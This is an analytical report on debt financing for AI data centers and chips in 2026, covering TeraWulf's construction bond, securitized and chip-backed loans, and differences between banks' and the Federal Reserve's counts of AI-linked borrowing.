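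WULF Compute also has to repay some of the principal every April and October, but the installments for each building start only after that building is complete. TeraWulf, the parent company, promised to provide more money if the bond and its earlier investment were not enough to finish the work on time. The bondholders' collateral includes nearly all of WULF Compute's assets, the parent's shares in it, and a designated Fluidstack bank account (TeraWulf, 2025). Until the expansion is finished, it also includes Google's warrants. The warrants are weak protection against a serious building problem, the most important risk during construction, because such a problem would also push down TeraWulf's shares and make the warrants worth less.

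Google's support has a larger gap. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* of October 14, 2025 explains that the support for each building begins only when Fluidstack's lease on it begins. If CB-5 is late, the subsidiary collects no rent on it but still pays interest, and the parent has to provide any extra money needed. After 180 days, or 300 if the cause is outside anyone's control, Fluidstack may cancel the lease. If it does, Google owes nothing for CB-5, because its promise covers missed payments and insolvency but not a cancellation over delay. Bondholders are then left with a claim on a half-finished or newly finished building with no tenant.

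Patkar thought tenants were unlikely to use these rights. Power is scarce, so a tenant that walked away from a late data center might wait years for another. He advised investors to treat any fall in prices over missed construction dates as a chance to buy. Events in New York give his argument some support. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the state paused environmental permits for hyperscale data centers on July 14, 2026, for up to a year. That should make a nearly finished building there harder to replace. But the argument depends on demand for computing staying strong. If demand fell, tenants would have a reason to leave just as landlords were struggling to find new ones. Morgan Stanley was the only bank managing the TeraWulf sale, so its strategists were reassuring investors about a kind of bond that their firm sells.

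The project has gone fairly well so far. TeraWulf (2026) said in its second-quarter results that it had delivered CB-3 in early July, which brought $600 million of Google's support into effect. By subtraction, that left $1.2 billion tied to CB-4 and $1.4 billion to CB-5. In November, Griffin (2026) reported in *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* that Fluidstack had equipment running in two of CB-4's four halls and would soon start paying rent there. TeraWulf expected to finish CB-4 by the end of the year and CB-5 by the end of March 2027. It had spent about $2.9 billion and had about $1 billion left to spend, so the bond equals roughly four fifths of the cost. Third-quarter lease revenue was $63 million, almost exactly one quarter's interest on the bond.

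Repaying the principal will be harder. TeraWulf expects its lease revenue to reach about $700 million a year by the end of March 2027. At that rate, it would collect about $2.45 billion in the three and a half years before the bond comes due, less than the $3.2 billion principal even before interest and running costs. Unless the company adds other money, it will probably have to refinance well over $1 billion in 2030. By then it should have working buildings and more than five years of rent still to come, which are much easier to borrow against.

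Google's support for TeraWulf's next project also won't cover the period before the rent starts. TeraWulf plans to build a data center in Kentucky for the AI company Anthropic, which has signed a 20-year lease worth about $19 billion, and to pay for part of it with project debt. If Anthropic defaults after its lease begins, Google will either take over the lease or make a payment that reduces the debt. TeraWulf estimates that the 401-megawatt project would cost $10–12 million per megawatt, or $4.0–4.8 billion in total.

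### Leveraged loans

Companies with low credit ratings can also borrow through leveraged loans, which banks arrange and mostly sell to investment funds. Most bonds pay a fixed rate, but the interest rate on these loans moves with short-term market rates, so payments could rise before a data center brings in any rent. The company's assets usually secure the loan. Borrowers can often repay early at little cost, which suits a developer that expects to borrow more cheaply once its building is fully leased.

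Campbell mentioned "high yield loans" among the ways investors were financing AI, but neither strategist gave an amount. Patkar's $40 billion may include some of these loans, since he called it the size of the "sector" and did not say it covered only bonds.

### Securitized debt on working data centers

Developers issue securitized debt once a data center is finished and tenants are paying. Morgan Stanley's July 2025 report described it as a way for them to pay off their original bank and construction loans. Payments on asset-backed securities (ABS) come from the data centers' income, while payments on commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) come from mortgages on the buildings. By mid-2025, about $50 billion of this debt was outstanding, two thirds of it ABS. Owners often expect to repay within five to seven years, usually by selling new bonds, so they depend on investors being willing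 to lend again.

Campbell stressed that investors in these deals don't face construction risk. Most deals combine several data centers in different regions with many tenants, and the owners have typically been in business for five to twenty years. A pool with 100 equal tenants loses 1% of its rent if one leaves, whereas TeraWulf would lose most of its expected rent if Fluidstack left Lake Mariner. Pooling protects investors much less against a general fall in demand for computing, when many tenants might leave or ask for lower rents at once. Campbell said investors therefore watch vacancies and turnover across the whole market.

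Ratings reflect the lower risk. At the end of 2024, 84% of S&P's data center ABS ratings were in the A category and another 14% were at BBB, both investment grade.

Data center securitization was the only market whose size Morgan Stanley had predicted well. Its July 2025 model projected $27 billion of data center ABS and CMBS for 2026, and in June 2026 Campbell expected around $30 billion. Cambridge Associates reports a similar bank forecast of more than $30 billion, an increase of nearly 50%. This market was probably easier to predict in part because owners can securitize only data centers that already have paying tenants, and those take years to build, whereas a hyperscaler can decide to sell $25 billion of unsecured bonds in a week.

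### Chip financing

Chip financing means borrowing against AI processors and servers, or against the income from renting them out. The chips often cost more than the building around them and wear out or go out of date much sooner. The building can last for decades, while Cleary Gottlieb puts the average life of an AI processor at about seven years and notes that some people think it could be as short as three.

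That is why these loans tend to be short and borrowers repay them in installments. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips, borrowing $8 billion of that for four years, and the chips lose a fifth of their original value each year.

| End of year | Value of the chips | Debt if all of it is due at the end | Debt with equal installments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8 billion | $8 billion | $6 billion |
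| 2 | $6 billion | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| 3 | $4 billion | $8 billion | $2 billion |
| 4 | $2 billion | $8 billion, now due | Nothing |

If the borrower pays only interest until the loan matures, the chips securing it are worth less than the debt from the second year, and $6 billion less by the fourth. If the borrower instead repays $2 billion a year, the chips are always worth $2 billion more than the remaining debt.

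The safer installment loan requires much larger payments at the start. At 8% interest, the borrower owes $2.64 billion in the first year, compared with $640 million on the interest-only loan, so it needs a customer who will pay for the computing power straight away. If the chips last only three years, they will be worth about $3.3 billion after two years, when the borrower still owes $4 billion. A year later they will be worth nothing, and the borrower will still owe $2 billion. At that point the lender depends on the customer's contract or on a guarantee.

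In June, Ajmera reported a shift toward such loans. This may reduce future issuance, because a fully repaid loan leaves nothing to refinance, whereas TeraWulf's bond will probably need refinancing. But a company that replaces its chips every four or five years may need a new loan each time.

### The Broadcom and Anthropic deal

In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone completed a $35 billion chip financing for Anthropic, according to GMT8 Press. A company created for the deal and backed by Broadcom raises the money, and Anthropic gets AI chips that Google designed and Broadcom makes. Google owns 14% of Anthropic, and Morgan Stanley arranged the deal and lent money to some of the investors in it.

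The structure gives the lenders more to rely on than the chips, whose resale value is uncertain, and Anthropic's promise to pay. But if Anthropic ran into trouble, Broadcom could in the same year lose a large customer and have to support the debt that financed its earlier sales. Morgan Stanley's loans to the investors are additional borrowing, but an AI debt count that includes the $35 billion would normally leave them out because the money pays for the same chips.

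Some of the money may come from retirement savings. GMT8 Press says Apollo's insurance company, Athene, is especially active in these deals. Athene sells annuities, which pay retirees a regular income, and invests the proceeds in companies that finance AI equipment.

The details of this loan are less certain than those of TeraWulf's bond. GMT8 Press gives no interest rate, maturity or repayment schedule, so it is only an inference that the loan follows the short, installment-based design. The translation calls Broadcom's support an "endorsement", which could mean a full guarantee or something much weaker, such as a promise to buy back the chips.

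### Adding up the types

Campbell and Patkar gave amounts for only some types of debt, and full-year amounts for even fewer. The table fills in two missing figures with estimates that are not Morgan Stanley's. If securitized deals came at an even pace, about $14 billion of the year's $30 billion would have been issued by June 18. Subtracting that and the other amounts given from $250 billion leaves up to $46 billion for the remaining types of debt.

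| Type of debt | January 1 to June 18, 2026 | Full year 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bonds in dollars | Over $100 billion | Not given |
| Hyperscaler bonds in other currencies | Over $50 billion | Not given |
| High-yield data center deals | About $40 billion | About $60 billion |
| Securitized data center debt | About $14 billion (reconstruction) | About $30 billion |
| Everything else | Up to $46 billion (reconstruction) | Not given |
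| Total | Close to $250 billion | About $500 billion (podcast) or nearly $570 billion (note) |

The $46 billion has to cover chipmakers' bonds, investment-grade bonds for single data centers, chip financing, and any leveraged loans outside the high-yield figure. It is an upper limit because both hyperscaler amounts are reported as "over" a round number. If hyperscalers had sold $165 billion of bonds, for example, only $31 billion would remain.

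For single data centers, GMT8 Press reports in a sentence about April that project finance made up 85% of high-yield supply and 40% of investment-grade supply. The 40% probably describes April alone, when one or two large projects could have raised it. If it applied to all AI-linked investment-grade debt since January, the hyperscalers' $150 billion would be at most 60% of that debt, and the investment-grade total would be at least $250 billion. That would leave no room for the $40 billion of high-yield deals.

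High-yield and securitized debt come to about $90 billion for the full year. That leaves $480 billion of the note's $570 billion, or $410 billion of the podcast's $500 billion, for other debt, from Amazon's bonds to chip loans. If hyperscalers kept selling bonds at the pace of the first five and a half months, they would reach about $325 billion by the end of December. Reaching $570 billion would then take $155 billion of the remaining types, more than three times the $46 billion that could have been issued by June 18. Reaching $500 billion would take only $85 billion. So the $570 billion forecast assumed that hyperscalers would borrow faster, that the smaller markets would grow very quickly, or some of both.

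Private loans could supply much of that growth, including $35 billion from the Broadcom and Anthropic deal alone, but it is unclear whether Morgan Stanley counts them. The bank's total rose by only about $14 billion between May 31 and June 18, so the podcast figure can't include the whole deal. Either the deal closed too late, the strategists used an old count, or the count excludes private loans. If it excludes them, the note probably does too, since its $236 billion for the end of May looks like an earlier reading of the same count. Private loans would then not explain why the note's forecast is higher than the podcast's.

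## What the total leaves out, and why other counts differ

Compilers of AI-linked debt differ in how they treat private loans and several other things. By late October 2026, published counts of the year's borrowing ranged from about $368 billion to more than $680 billion. No count is definitive, because a company can spend borrowed money on anything, and compilers have to decide how much of it was for AI.

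### Deciding which debt is for AI

Suppose a cloud company takes in $40 billion from its operations. It plans to spend $40 billion on AI data centers and $10 billion on buying back its own shares, so it sells a $10 billion bond and tells investors that the money is for the data centers. If nobody had bought the bond, the company would probably have canceled the buyback and built the data centers anyway, so the bond in effect paid for the buyback.

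Large companies often don't name a project when they sell bonds. They cite "general corporate purposes", a standard phrase that lets them spend the money as they like. Someone adding up AI-linked debt can count everything that certain companies borrow, only debt whose stated use is AI, or only debt that is secured by data centers or chips or will be repaid from the income they generate.

The choice of counting method makes a big difference. In a hypothetical month, a hyperscaler sells $20 billion of bonds for general corporate purposes and another $4 billion to buy a film studio. A developer sells $5 billion of bonds to build a data center, and a power company sells $3 billion to build a gas plant that will supply it. Counting by issuer gives $29 billion, including the $4 billion for the film studio. Counting by stated use gives $8 billion, and counting by asset gives $5 billion. The last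 two methods leave out the hyperscaler's $20 billion even if it spends all of that money on chips.

Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs both seem to mix these methods. They include hyperscalers' bonds whatever the money is for, and add deals that finance particular data centers or chips. Some companies are still hard to classify, such as SpaceX, whose $25 billion bond sale in June is large enough to change a total noticeably.

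Even people at the same bank can describe the same figure differently. On Goldman Sachs' August podcast, Lynam said hyperscalers sold $108 billion of debt worldwide in 2025. Her colleague Zach Ablon then said he believed $108 billion was the total for all AI-related issuance in the investment-grade market that year. The second category should include other companies' bonds, so the two totals are unlikely to be identical.

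### The main counts of 2026

Besides the two banks, three organizations published counts that commentators often compare with Morgan Stanley's. PIMCO (2026), a large American bond manager, counted about $136 billion of hyperscaler bonds that qualify for the main bond indexes, plus $58 billion of investment-grade and high-yield debt for data centers. Its page is undated, but its total for future leases matches the one in Morgan Stanley's June research, which suggests that PIMCO published the page in late spring or early summer.

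Bloomberg counted nearly $368 billion in bonds from cloud companies and data center developers by October 29, according to *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (董, 2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's article. That was more than six times the total for the same period of 2025.

The highest figure comes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its November 13 financial stability report put new debt for "advanced computing" at more than $680 billion by October, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

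| Compiler | Counted up to | Amount | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | May 31 | Nearly $236 billion | AI-linked debt worldwide; treatment of private loans unclear |
| PIMCO | Around June (inferred) | About $194 billion | Index-eligible hyperscaler bonds, and investment-grade and high-yield data center debt |
| Goldman Sachs | August 3 | Nearly $500 billion | Hyperscalers' debt ($194 billion) and that of other AI-related borrowers |
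| Federal Reserve | October | Over $680 billion | Advanced-computing debt, excluding some private placements |
| Bloomberg | October 29 | Nearly $368 billion | Bonds from cloud companies and data center developers |

PIMCO's row and Goldman's figure for hyperscalers both come to $194 billion, but only by coincidence. PIMCO's sum includes $58 billion for data centers, much of which companies other than hyperscalers presumably borrowed, and Goldman's count extends later into the year.

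### What the Federal Reserve counts

The Fed's report was the first of at least six to include a section on how companies are paying for data centers. Its count of $680 billion is about five times the $130 billion it counted for all of 2023. Advanced computing made up about 31% of the investment-grade debt that companies outside finance sold in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Fed also estimated that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt for advanced computing was outstanding, built up over several years.

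EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the measure includes, though its headline figure is a separate market tally. The Fed counted public deals and Rule 144A private deals, but not Section 4(a)(2) placements. Both provisions are part of American securities law, which generally requires a company to register bonds with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before offering them to the public.

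Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act exempts a company's own sales from registration when they involve no public offering. For example, a developer might negotiate a $2 billion loan note directly with three insurers who expect to keep it until the developer repays. No public document has to describe the deal, so it is hard for outsiders to count.

Rule 144A is a safe harbor for resales, according to the law firm Troutman (2013), so a seller who meets its conditions doesn't have to register the securities. The buyers must be "qualified institutional buyers", which are mostly institutions with at least $100 million invested in securities. In a typical deal, the borrower sells the whole bond issue to a few banks, which immediately resell it to many funds and insurers. Those investors can then trade the bonds among themselves without SEC registration, according to CDIAC, a California state agency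 that advises local governments on debt. The bonds therefore trade much like public ones, although they are legally private.

In a Rule 144A deal, the borrower's first sale to the banks usually relies on Section 4(a)(2). The Fed's exclusion therefore makes sense only if it is limited to placements that the first buyers do not resell under Rule 144A.

Including Rule 144A deals matters most for riskier borrowers. Mayer Brown's *Capital markets in the United States* (2026) says that companies typically register investment-grade bonds but sell high-yield bonds through private placements or Rule 144A deals. A count of registered bonds alone would miss most of the former bitcoin miners now building data centers. Leaving out other private placements excludes a large part of private credit, and the measure probably excludes ordinary bank loans too, because US law doesn't normally treat them as securities.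 Even the largest of the five counts is therefore incomplete. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report, says that sizable private credit deals make it harder to measure how much advanced-computing debt is outstanding.

### Differences of scope and differences of date

Bloomberg's and the Fed's counts end at most a few weeks apart, yet the Fed's is more than $310 billion higher. Nearly all of that gap must come from what each count includes. Bloomberg's figure covers bonds from two groups of companies, while the Fed's term, "advanced computing," could also include chipmakers, securitized debt and other borrowers. The EconoTimes article describes the $368 billion as investment-grade only, but in 董's summary it is part of a worldwide total that includes junk bonds, so adding high-yield data center deals to it would count them twice.

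Their different dates could explain the whole difference between Goldman's count and the Fed's. Goldman's total was nearly $500 billion in seven months, or about $70 billion a month. At that pace, it would have reached about $675 billion by mid-October. The two totals therefore don't conflict, though the organizations may not count the same things.

The gap between Goldman's and Morgan Stanley's totals is too large for their different dates to explain. Going from Morgan Stanley's $236 billion at the end of May to Goldman's almost $500 billion on August 3 would have taken about $130 billion of borrowing a month, far more than the roughly $74 billion Morgan Stanley counted for April, its busiest month up to then. The hyperscalers account for little of the difference. Morgan Stanley had them at over $150 billion by mid-June and Goldman at $194 billion by early August, a believable increase for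 six or seven weeks. For all other borrowers, Morgan Stanley's figure was less than $100 billion and Goldman's was about $300 billion. Goldman was probably counting types of debt or company that Morgan Stanley leaves out.

PIMCO's total is about $42 billion below Morgan Stanley's. If the two counts end at about the same time, most of the difference again comes from which debt they include. Bond indexes include only bonds that meet rules on things like size, rating and currency, and PIMCO's two categories don't seem to cover chipmakers' ordinary bonds.

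Percentages can differ even when compilers count the same debt, because they may divide it by different totals. Ablon said AI-related debt was about 18% of investment-grade issuance in 2026, well below the Fed's 31%. But the Fed leaves banks and other financial companies out of the market it measures. If those companies sell two fifths of all investment-grade bonds, 18% of the whole market is 30% of the rest, almost the same as the Fed's share.

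The same adjustment doesn't close the gap for earlier years. Ablon put AI's share at 1% in 2024, or less than 2% without financial companies, while the Fed's "less than 6%" for 2023 suggests a much higher share. The Fed seems to have labeled more of the old borrowing as advanced computing, perhaps because it includes technology companies' ordinary bonds from before the AI boom. A stricter definition makes the early totals smaller and the growth since then look faster, which is a good reason to be careful with growth rates such as Morgan Stanley's 357%.

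Because of these differences, neither the Fed's $680 billion nor Bloomberg's $368 billion shows whether borrowing had already passed Morgan Stanley's $570 billion forecast or was falling short of it. A fair test needs Morgan Stanley's own later counts or another count with the same rules.

### Private credit and bank loans in Morgan Stanley's count

The public evidence doesn't establish whether Morgan Stanley includes private credit, but it suggests the bank leaves most of it out. GMT8 Press calls the $236 billion "AI-related bonds", discusses it under a heading about the public market, and gives a breakdown in shares of bond supply. The missing $35 billion from the Anthropic chip deal and Goldman's much larger figure for borrowers other than hyperscalers also suggest this. But Reuters used the broader word "debt" and mentioned private chip financing in its summary of the note.

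There is even less evidence on whether the total includes bank loans. Campbell mentioned high-yield loans, which shows that Morgan Stanley's strategists follow them, but not that they add them to the total. Loans that banks make and keep on their own books are even less likely to be included, because the strategists update their count from market data.

If the forecast leaves out private credit, it could be missing about $200 billion of borrowing in 2026. In its July 2025 model, the bank expected private credit to supply $800 billion over four years, an average of $200 billion a year. Adding that average to the $570 billion would bring the 2026 total to about $770 billion. This is a rough estimate, since the same model's bond forecast was badly wrong.

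Goldman has trouble with the categories too. Lynam said private infrastructure and real estate funds had been doing much of the lending for data centers, and that some of it now appeared under private credit, venture debt or private equity. A count of only the funds with "private credit" in their name will leave out some of these loans.

Bank supervisors have better access to lenders' records than outside analysts do, but Fed officials think their existing data may miss banks' indirect exposure, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026). The Fed estimated that the largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to large technology companies, data center developers, private credit vehicles and others involved in advanced computing. That figure includes utilities and technology companies that borrow for many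 reasons, so it isn't a count of AI loans. It also includes loans to funds that lend the money on to developers, so adding it to a private credit total would count that money twice.

### Commitments that never enter a debt count

A company can commit to years of payments without borrowing. Morgan Stanley's accounting team, led by Todd Castagno, estimated these commitments in research that GMT8 Press summarized alongside the debt forecast. In November the Fed published larger totals for seven companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Broadcom and Nvidia. It found more than $1 trillion of leases that had not begun and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments.

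The Fed did not break down its second total. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, tried to rebuild it from the companies' filings. The rebuilt total is $3.18 trillion, slightly above the firm's reading of the Fed's chart, so the breakdown is a useful approximation.

| Type of commitment | Morgan Stanley, June 2026 | Cape Fear Advisors, around June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leases signed but not begun | About $822 billion | $1.14 trillion |
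| Purchase and supply contracts | About $982 billion | $1.93 trillion |
| Guarantees for other companies | Not given | $115 billion at most |
| Unpaid bills for capex | About $110 billion | Not included |

Hyperscalers sign leases on data centers long before developers finish them, but accounting rules don't require a company to record a lease as a liability until it can use the building. PIMCO also puts these leases at $822 billion, and says they totaled $675 billion at the end of February. Microsoft alone had $329 billion by the middle of the year, according to the filings Cape Fear used.

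Leases also make companies' spending harder to compare. Morgan Stanley estimated that Microsoft's capex would be 33% of its sales in fiscal 2026, or 44% if finance leases, which are close to purchases, counted as capex. Oracle's share would rise from 76% to 101%. A company that rents more of its data centers can look more cautious than one that builds them, even if both have promised to pay similar amounts.

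Purchase commitments are orders for things like chips and electricity. A company doesn't normally record them as liabilities until the supplier delivers, unless it expects to lose money on the contract. Morgan Stanley's $982 billion total for these commitments covers the hyperscalers and Nvidia. Cape Fear's total is almost twice as large, although Broadcom appears to be the only extra company. Some of the difference may come from new orders, but the two totals probably also define commitments differently. Alphabet accounts for $707 billion of the higher total, and its contracts cover energy and content as well as supplies, so not all of that money is for AI.

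Unpaid bills are already on the balance sheet as accounts payable, although GMT8 Press lists them as an off-balance-sheet exposure. Bond analysts don't count them as debt. The translation's headline total of $1.8 trillion matches the leases and purchase commitments without the $110 billion in unpaid bills. The translation says that Oracle's "days payable", a measure of how long a company takes to pay suppliers, rose 370% in a year. The usual formula compares unpaid bills with the cost of goods sold, so a surge in construction bills can raise the measure even if Oracle pays as quickly as before.

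Guarantees are promises to pay if someone else can't, or if an asset turns out to be worth less than expected. Google's support for TeraWulf's tenant is an example of the first kind. Meta gave the second kind for its Louisiana data center, promising that the buildings would keep a certain value. It has recorded no liability for this because it considers a payment improbable. In August Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion at an Ohio data center campus that SB Energy is developing, almost as much as all the guarantees Cape Fear found at the seven companies around the end of June.

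Debt counts leave out equity because the company doesn't have to pay it back. If a developer builds a $10 billion data center with $2 billion from shareholders and $8 billion of bonds, a debt count includes only the $8 billion. Lynam said some hyperscalers had already sold shares as well as bonds. Hyperscalers and chip designers also buy stakes in smaller AI companies that borrow, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). These stakes aren't counted as debt, although the investor may have sold bonds to help pay for them.

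### Why commitments and debt don't add up

The Fed describes its off-balance-sheet totals as undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with debt. If a hyperscaler agrees to rent a data center for $1 billion a year for 20 years, the lease adds $20 billion to its commitments. But a payment due in 2046 costs less than one due today, because the company can invest the money in the meantime. At an interest rate of 5%, the 20 payments are worth about $12.5 billion now. When the lease begins, the company takes $20 billion off its list of future leases and records a liability of about $12.5 billion, though it owes the same rent.

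Debt counts, by contrast, leave out future interest. If the developer borrows $10 billion at 5% and repays it in equal installments over 20 years, it will pay about $16 billion in total, but the issuance count includes only the $10 billion borrowed. An undiscounted lease therefore looks larger than a bond that requires the same payments.

Adding leases to bonds can also count the same money twice. The developer in this example will use the hyperscaler's rent to repay its bond. Adding the $20 billion lease to the $10 billion bond gives $30 billion, but the hyperscaler makes only one set of payments, which funds only one data center. This overlap is widespread because developers rely on such leases to get construction loans.

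Purchase contracts can overlap with each other. Microsoft may order chips from Nvidia, which may then order parts for those chips from its suppliers, and a total that covers both companies would include both orders. Purchase contracts can also overlap with debt. If Microsoft orders $5 billion of chips and later sells a $5 billion bond to pay for them, adding the order and the bond together would give $10 billion for a $5 billion purchase.

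A company may never have to pay anything under a guarantee. Nvidia would pay under its Ohio guarantee only if a tenant became insolvent or failed to make up a missed payment, and the most it could owe falls over 20 years. Meta's maximum exposure at its Louisiana site includes both the rent and the guarantee of the buildings' value. Meta could owe both, but the guarantee should not be counted as money it already expects to pay.

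The commitments are still risky, because a lease that a company can't cancel is almost as binding as a bond. Morgan Stanley's forecast doesn't show how many of these leases companies have signed. The totals are most useful for showing how much the companies might have to pay if many of their customers and partners ran into trouble at once. Lichtenberg reports that Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr similarly described the $3 trillion as a "potential maximum nominal value".

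### The Bank of England's $4 trillion

The Bank of England estimates hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, EconoTimes reported on November 28, two days after the Bank published its *Financial Stability Report* (2026). That is about seven times Morgan Stanley's forecast for new debt in 2026, because the estimate includes off-balance-sheet contracts as well as borrowing, and covers obligations that hyperscalers have built up and may pay over decades.

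The Fed's figures give a total similar to the Bank of England's. Barr expected the seven companies' debt to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026, and adding that to more than $3 trillion of commitments gives roughly $4 trillion. (EconoTimes says their debt had already passed $800 billion by the middle of the year, but Lichtenberg quotes Barr directly.) However, the Fed's group includes Nvidia and Broadcom, which are not hyperscalers, and Nvidia's supply contracts alone came to $279 billion in Cape Fear's rebuild. Without the two chipmakers, the Fed's total would be well below $4 trillion, so the Bank of England must be using later figures, a wider range of commitments or a broader group of companies.

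## Issuance from January to May 2026 against the forecast

Morgan Stanley had counted nearly $236 billion in AI-linked debt issuance by May 31. Four companies raised about two thirds of it in six large bond sales.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Amount | Currencies | Maturities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2 | Oracle | $25 billion | Dollars | 3 to 40 years |
| February 9–10 | Alphabet | Almost $32 billion | Dollars, pounds, Swiss francs | 3 to 100 years |
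| March 10–11 | Amazon | $53.8 billion | Dollars, euros | 2 to 50 years (dollar bonds) |
| April 30 | Meta | $25 billion | Dollars | Up to 40 years |
| Early May | Alphabet | $16.7 billion | Euros, Canadian dollars | 5 to 30 years (Canadian bonds) |
| May 15 | Alphabet | $3.6 billion | Yen | Seven parts, one of five years |

Oracle sold its bonds in eight parts (The Star, *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears*, 2026). A day earlier, it had announced that it would also raise about $25 billion of equity during the year (Bloomberg, *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave*, 2026).

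A week later, in less than 24 hours, Alphabet raised almost $32 billion (Bloomberg's *Alphabet Sells Almost $32 Billion Bonds as Tech Races to Fund AI*, 2026). Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in $20 Billion USD-Denominated Bonds Offering* (2026) lists the seven pieces of the $20 billion dollar portion, from $2.5 billion due in 2029 at 3.7% interest to $1.75 billion due in 2066 at 5.75%. Offering different maturities attracts buyers with different needs. A fund that may have to repay clients soon might choose the three-year notes, while a life insurer with payments to make decades from now might choose the 40-year ones.

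The rest was in pounds and Swiss francs. It included a 100-year bond of about £1 billion, which made up less than 5% of what Alphabet borrowed that week. Technology companies almost never borrow for that long, and Global Finance gives a 1997 Motorola bond as the closest precedent. Michael Brown, an analyst at the broker Pepperstone, told the magazine that Alphabet may expect the real value of the repayment to fall over time. With inflation at 2% a year, £1 billion in 2126 would buy what about £138 million buys today.

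Cambridge Associates put Alphabet's and Oracle's combined borrowing in February at nearly $60 billion. The individual sales come to about $57 billion.

Amazon's bond sale in March was the largest by any company up to then. It raised $37 billion in dollars and, the next day, €14.5 billion, beating the $49 billion record Verizon had held since 2013, according to IFR's *Amazon makes market history with largest corporate bond sale ever* (2026). Transport Topics' *Amazon Raises $37B From US Bond Sale That Could Hit $50B* reported that the dollar bonds came in 11 parts, the longest due in 2076. IFR wrote that Amazon needed the money partly to buy a large stake in OpenAI, so some of this AI-linked debt may have paid for shares rather than directly for data centers.

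Meta followed on April 30 with $25 billion of debt in six parts, according to a regulatory filing cited by Reuters (2026). The longest part matures in 2066, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Meta Looks to Raise as Much as $25 Billion* (2026).

Alphabet returned to the bond market twice in May. It first sold €9 billion and C$8.5 billion of bonds, worth $10.5 billion and $6.2 billion according to Treasury & Risk's *Alphabet returns to euro debt market for latest AI megabond deal* (2026). Alphabet said it would use the proceeds for "general corporate purposes", possibly including repaying old debt, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in €9 Billion Offering and Inaugural C$8.5 Billion Offering* (2026). It then sold ¥576.5 billion of bonds, which Reuters' *Alphabet sells yen bonds worth $3.6 billion* (2026) reported was the largest yen issue by a foreign company. The previous record was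 Berkshire Hathaway's ¥430 billion in 2019.

### Checking the deals against the totals

The six rounds total about $156 billion. *In 5 Months, Big Tech Has Borrowed More* (Duprey, 2026) cites $159 billion from the data company Dealogic for all the bonds that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold from January to May. The difference is only about $3 billion, so the table is unlikely to be missing a large sale, and Microsoft cannot have sold much.

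One Amazon sale is hard to date. ANI (2026), an Indian news agency, reported around June 10 that Amazon had "recently" sold C$14 billion of bonds, worth about $10 billion. Including this sale would bring the five-month total to $166 billion, well above Dealogic's figure, so it probably took place in June.

Bloomberg's figures for Alphabet don't quite match either. In mid-May, Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo* (2026) said the yen sale would bring Alphabet's total to close to $60 billion, but the sales it listed add up to about $52 billion. Bloomberg may have rounded up or included other borrowing. Dealogic's total is too small to include the difference.

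The deals match the hyperscaler figures from Morgan Stanley's June 18 podcast, which were over $100 billion in dollars and over $50 billion in other currencies. The six rounds included $107 billion in dollars and about $49 billion in other currencies, or $59 billion counting Amazon's Canadian bonds. The match is further evidence that the bank counts these bonds in full.

### How a few sales made the busy months

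GMT8 Press gives a monthly figure only for April, when issuance was just over $74 billion, the highest of the year so far. Issuance in the other four months totaled about $162 billion, an average of about $40 billion a month.

Based on the dates of the large sales, borrowers must have issued at least $57 billion in February, $54 billion in March and $20 billion in May. Subtracting those amounts and April's from $236 billion leaves at most $31 billion for January. The actual January figure was probably much lower, since smaller borrowers must also have sold some debt in the other months.

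March's total was at most April's $74 billion, so Amazon's two-day sale made up at least 70% of March's borrowing. April depended less on one company. Meta's $25 billion was about a third of the total, and loans and bonds for individual data centers made up much of the rest. GMT8 Press reports that project finance made up 40% of investment-grade supply, apparently in April alone. If so, Meta's ordinary bonds would be part of the other 60%, and April's investment-grade debt would total at least $42 billion, including at least $17 billion of project finance.

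Even so, April set a record only because Meta sold bonds on the last day of the month. If Meta had waited until May 1, April's total would have been about $49 billion, less than February's or March's. Meta's bonds would probably also count toward May if deals were dated by when the bonds are delivered and paid for, which can be days after the sale is agreed. Alphabet, for example, agreed to sell its dollar bonds on February 9 but was due to deliver them and collect the money on February 13.

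Large sales tend to bunch together because companies often borrow soon after they publish quarterly results, when investors have new figures. Meta sold its bonds the day after raising its capex forecast. Borrowers also wait for calm markets. Bloomberg reported in April that highly rated companies had spent the previous month borrowing during short breaks in the market turmoil, and that investors withdrew more than $5 billion from funds holding US investment-grade debt in the last week of March. Some of April's borrowing may have been delayed from March.

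### A straight line to $570 billion

Borrowers sold $236 billion of AI-linked debt from January to May 2026, or about $47.2 billion a month. At that pace, the total for the year would be about $566 billion. To reach Morgan Stanley's forecast of about $570 billion, they had to sell another $334 billion from June to December, or about $47.7 billion a month, which is about 1% more than the monthly average through May.

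The match is even closer by days. January to May has 151 days, and $236 billion divided by 151 and multiplied by 365 is about $570 billion. The forecast could therefore have been produced from the bank's count alone, though Morgan Stanley may have used a different method, such as estimating what each group of borrowers would need.

This is odd because, according to Ajmera's summary, the bank expected issuance to "ramp" in the second half of the year. Any ramp should have produced a higher total. If borrowing had run 20% faster from June onward, for example, the year's total would have been about $632 billion.

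Several explanations could reconcile the two statements, though no public information shows which is correct. The second half starts in July, so the bank may have expected a quiet June. If June brought only $20 billion, issuance from July to December would have to average about $52 billion a month to reach the forecast, 11% more than the pace through May. The strategists may also have set the yearly total before the strong spring and not yet raised it, or have preferred a cautious number.

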